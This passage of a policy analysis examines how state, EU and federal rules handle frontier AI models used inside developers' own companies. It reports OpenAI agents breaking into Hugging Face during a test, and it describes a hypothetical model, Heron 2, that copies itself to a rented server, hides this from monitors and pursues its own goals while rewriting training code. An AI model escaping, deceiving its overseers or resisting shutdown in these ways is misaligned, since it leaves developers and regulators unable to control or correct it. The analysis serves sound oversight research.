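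If somebody takes a model's weights, or the developer loses control of a model, California normally requires a report only if the incident injures or kills someone. If Heron 2 copied itself to a rented server and nobody got hurt, a company that had signed the EU's Code of Practice would have to report the escape within five days, but California might not require a report. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If Heron 2 had hidden the copying from the company's monitors, the developer might have to report it even if nobody was injured.

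That exception does not apply to deception during a test designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's July 2026 test was designed to provoke hacking, so the company could not easily have relied on this limit. But someone would still have had to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI, because the break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and caused no known damage on the scale of $1 billion.

### How much use is extensive?

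The law does not define "extensively". Kwon and Casper suggest that the threshold could depend on how long or how much staff use a model, how far they connect it to other systems, or how much they rely on its output. A week's trial by ten engineers would hardly count, while a thousand agents writing training code clearly would. The company decides the cases in between, and it can describe months of growing use as a trial.

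The word "extensively" appears in only one of the duties, the review of risks and safeguards. The company must manage the risks of internal use and summarise its assessments however small that use is. But the review is the only duty linked to the decision to start using a model extensively, so a company that sets a high threshold for "extensively" can postpone the review until staff already depend on the model.

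The company must summarise "any assessment" it makes, but the law sets no minimum number of assessments, so how much the state learns depends largely on what the company has promised in its framework.

### Employees who raise the alarm

Since outsiders cannot see internal use, California relies partly on employees. A developer may not punish staff whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents for warning the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger to the public. If a dismissed employee sues and shows that the warning contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

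Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, give each person who files a report monthly updates, and normally share the reports with their directors at least once a quarter. These requirements might have helped at OpenAI, where the warning signs in May did not reach the company's leaders in time.

An ordinary engineer who notices that Heron 2 has altered a training script may fall outside these special protections, because their job does not involve managing risk. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations, but the most useful thing an engineer could report may be strange behaviour that breaks no rule.

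### New York's faster deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses much the same wording about internal use, including the undefined "extensively". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act closer to California's. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so developers have no duties under it yet. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the risks of internal use among the topics a developer's framework must still cover.

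The amending bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, differs from California's law in several ways:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| First report of a critical incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Summaries on internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to |
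| Registration | None | A statement naming the company, its main owners and its contacts, renewed at least every two years |
| Special whistleblower rules | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules and consider further reporting requirements. The office could probably use those rules to define "extensively" without new legislation. However, the act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. If Heron 2 stays on computers in California and only staff there use it, the act does not require anyone to tell New York about it.

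### A model that changes every day

Kwon and Casper compared the two state laws with the EU's rules and a federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps in all four. The texts leave unclear which internal uses count, the checks suit finished products better than models that keep changing, and authorities cannot independently find out what companies are running.

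| | Which internal use counts? | What about later changes? | What can the authority learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules | Probably most operational use, but the boundaries are untested | The provider decides which changes are material | Detailed reports only when a model goes on the market |
| California | Depends partly on "extensively" | Three-monthly summaries; the company decides which changes matter | Summaries without the underlying test data |
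| New York | The same, but only with a link to the state | The same | The same, plus a register of developers but not of their internal models |
| Federal evaluation bill | Its ban on non-compliant models applies only when a model leaves the developer | Annual updates to Congress | Code, training data and weights, if it knows whom to ask |

The federal bill gives the strongest right to information, but that right is hard to use. The Department of Energy could demand Heron 2's weights and code, but only if it knew that the company had a model the bill covered. Kwon and Casper argue that a company could run a highly capable internal system for years, in breach of the bill, without the government finding out. New York's register helps because the state can at least see from it which companies to ask.

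Their example of the second gap is a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February, as staff train it further, connect it to new tools and give it more work. By March it may be able to do much more, but the company has judged each change too small to disclose.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose Heron 2 scores 30 points on a test of its ability to sabotage code, and the company treats any change that raises the score by less than 5% as immaterial. On each of the 20 working days in February 2027, an adjustment raises the score by 2%. At the end of the month the score is

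30 × 1.02²⁰ ≈ 44.6.

Heron 2 has become almost 50% better at sabotage, though no single day's change came close to the limit. If the company had compared each new version with the one it assessed in January, it would have found a total increase of more than 5% on the third day, because 1.02³ ≈ 1.06.

A rule that companies must compare a model with the last version they properly assessed would therefore remove much of this problem with little effort, but not all of it. Connecting Heron 2 to other agents might make it more dangerous without changing its score, and staff might create a dozen variants for different jobs that then develop separately. The company's quarterly summary would eventually arrive, but Kwon and Casper point out that it need not include the scores.

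They also consider making duties depend on how a company uses a model, such as whether it relies on the model's work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. This would catch the right cases, but authorities would depend on companies to describe the use truthfully. A limit on the total computing power staff may use to run a model would be easier to verify, but it might catch a harmless model that answers many emails and miss a dangerous one that makes a few changes to training code. Combining the two seems best, so that a company must register a model that exceeds the computing limit, and how closely the model is examined depends on its tasks.

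### Federal bills after the Hugging Face break-in

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop their most powerful systems and to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down the system, and a company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

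Covered incidents include a model interfering with an order to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or gaining access to its own weights without permission. An incident would count even if nobody was hurt, so the bill would cover some escapes that California's law does not. It would also cover some failures in everyday internal work, such as Heron 2 pursuing a goal of its own while rewriting the training code.

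But the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's models were taking a structured test when they broke into Hugging Face, so Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power. The sponsors had cited the break-in to support the bill. The timing may explain the mismatch. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in.

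An exclusion for tests makes sense in principle. Testers try to make models misbehave, and if they had to report every success, the government would receive thousands of useless reports and companies might test less. A company would have more trouble using the exclusion after an escape, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not OpenAI's controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so the company could still argue that the exclusion applies. Congress could settle this by limiting the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test.

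The bill also doesn't clearly cover models that never leave their developer. It applies to companies that sell access to a powerful system and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A company that sold nothing would be exempt, and it's unclear whether one that sells Heron would also have to be able to shut down Heron 2. The government could revise these definitions by rule.

The SAFE AI Act is a more ambitious proposal. According to a press release of 19 November from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), it would include mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, penalties and a power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The three sponsors have since published a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts it among the most comprehensive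 federal proposals so far. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

Placing evaluators inside the company is the most direct answer to Kwon and Casper's third gap. An evaluator working at the Californian company could learn in February that staff were adjusting Heron 2 every day, instead of reading a summary in April. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data. AI evaluators would have few agreed tests for judging a new model, whereas nuclear inspectors can compare a reactor with detailed technical standards. They would also need enough independence to contradict people they worked beside every day.

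A licence for releasing models would not cover models used only inside a company. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, another recent bill, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, according to Hashim and colleagues. If the Californian developer never released Heron 2, it would not need that approval.

### The developers' own gates

Companies can impose checks on themselves much faster than legislatures can. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was one such check, and OpenAI's new rule on pausing work after severe alerts is another. OpenAI adopted its rule within weeks of the break-in, whereas RAISE will take effect about a year after Hochul first signed it.

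In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced an experiment in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work on making models more capable.

Two weeks contain ten working days, half of what the EU's Code considers appropriate for most full risk assessments. The delay may cost less than it seems to, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the old model lets them work at twice the pace they would manage without AI, and the new one at 2.5 times. In 14 days they complete 28 days' worth of unaided work instead of 35. Once they have the new model, they need

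7 ÷ 2.5 = 2.8 days

to make up the difference. If the new model is a much bigger improvement, waiting costs more, and the company has a stronger reason to end the experiment. Unfortunately, that is also when two weeks of testing would be most valuable.

A wait helps only if people use it to look for problems and are willing to extend it when they find some. Anthropic decides what to test, judges the results and can drop the rule. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups objected that such commitments "are ultimately only voluntary". They asked for independent, mandatory examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally".

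### Who checks, who sees and who can stop

Law and voluntary policy are less separate than the letter suggests, because in California a large developer that breaks its own published framework risks a penalty. If Anthropic wrote the 14-day wait into its framework, using a new model for capabilities research on the tenth day could be a violation. Anthropic can abandon the promise without breaching its duty to follow the framework if the promise appears only in an essay.

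This is a clever way to regulate a technology that changes faster than legislation, because companies supply the details and the state makes them binding. But it also gives companies a reason to keep the details vague. A developer can also weaken its framework and then take up to 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change.

| | Who checks internal use? | Who sees the result? | Who can stop it? |
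|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | The developer | State officials, in summary; the public sees the framework | The developer; the state can seek penalties |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The developer | Homeland Security, after a covered incident | Homeland Security, after a covered incident |
| SAFE AI draft | The developer and government evaluators | The government | The government, in an emergency |
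| Company policy alone | The developer, and any outsider it invites | Whoever the developer chooses | The developer |

The state laws improve on voluntary policy mainly by requiring a company to tell the state something about internal use, even when the news is embarrassing. They also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. When Anthropic gave the public less precise figures than it gave METR, readers depended on Anthropic's willingness to invite a reviewer. But California's summaries are confidential too. The public will get only an annual report, starting in 2027, with anonymised, combined information on critical incidents.

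Under both state laws, the developer still assesses itself, and officials have no routine way to verify what it tells them. The White House may change this sooner than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its AI task force, the SI Force, has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. These auditors could examine internal use if their contracts allowed it, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor has some influence over how thorough the audit is.

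The state laws are weakest on stopping the work, because neither gives an official the power to stop a company's own engineers. A $1 million penalty would hardly affect a company with $20 billion in revenue, since it is 0.005% of that sum. The EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million. The federal government has shown that it can act faster against sales. The export controls of June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all customers until 1 July, as Tom's Hardware recounts.
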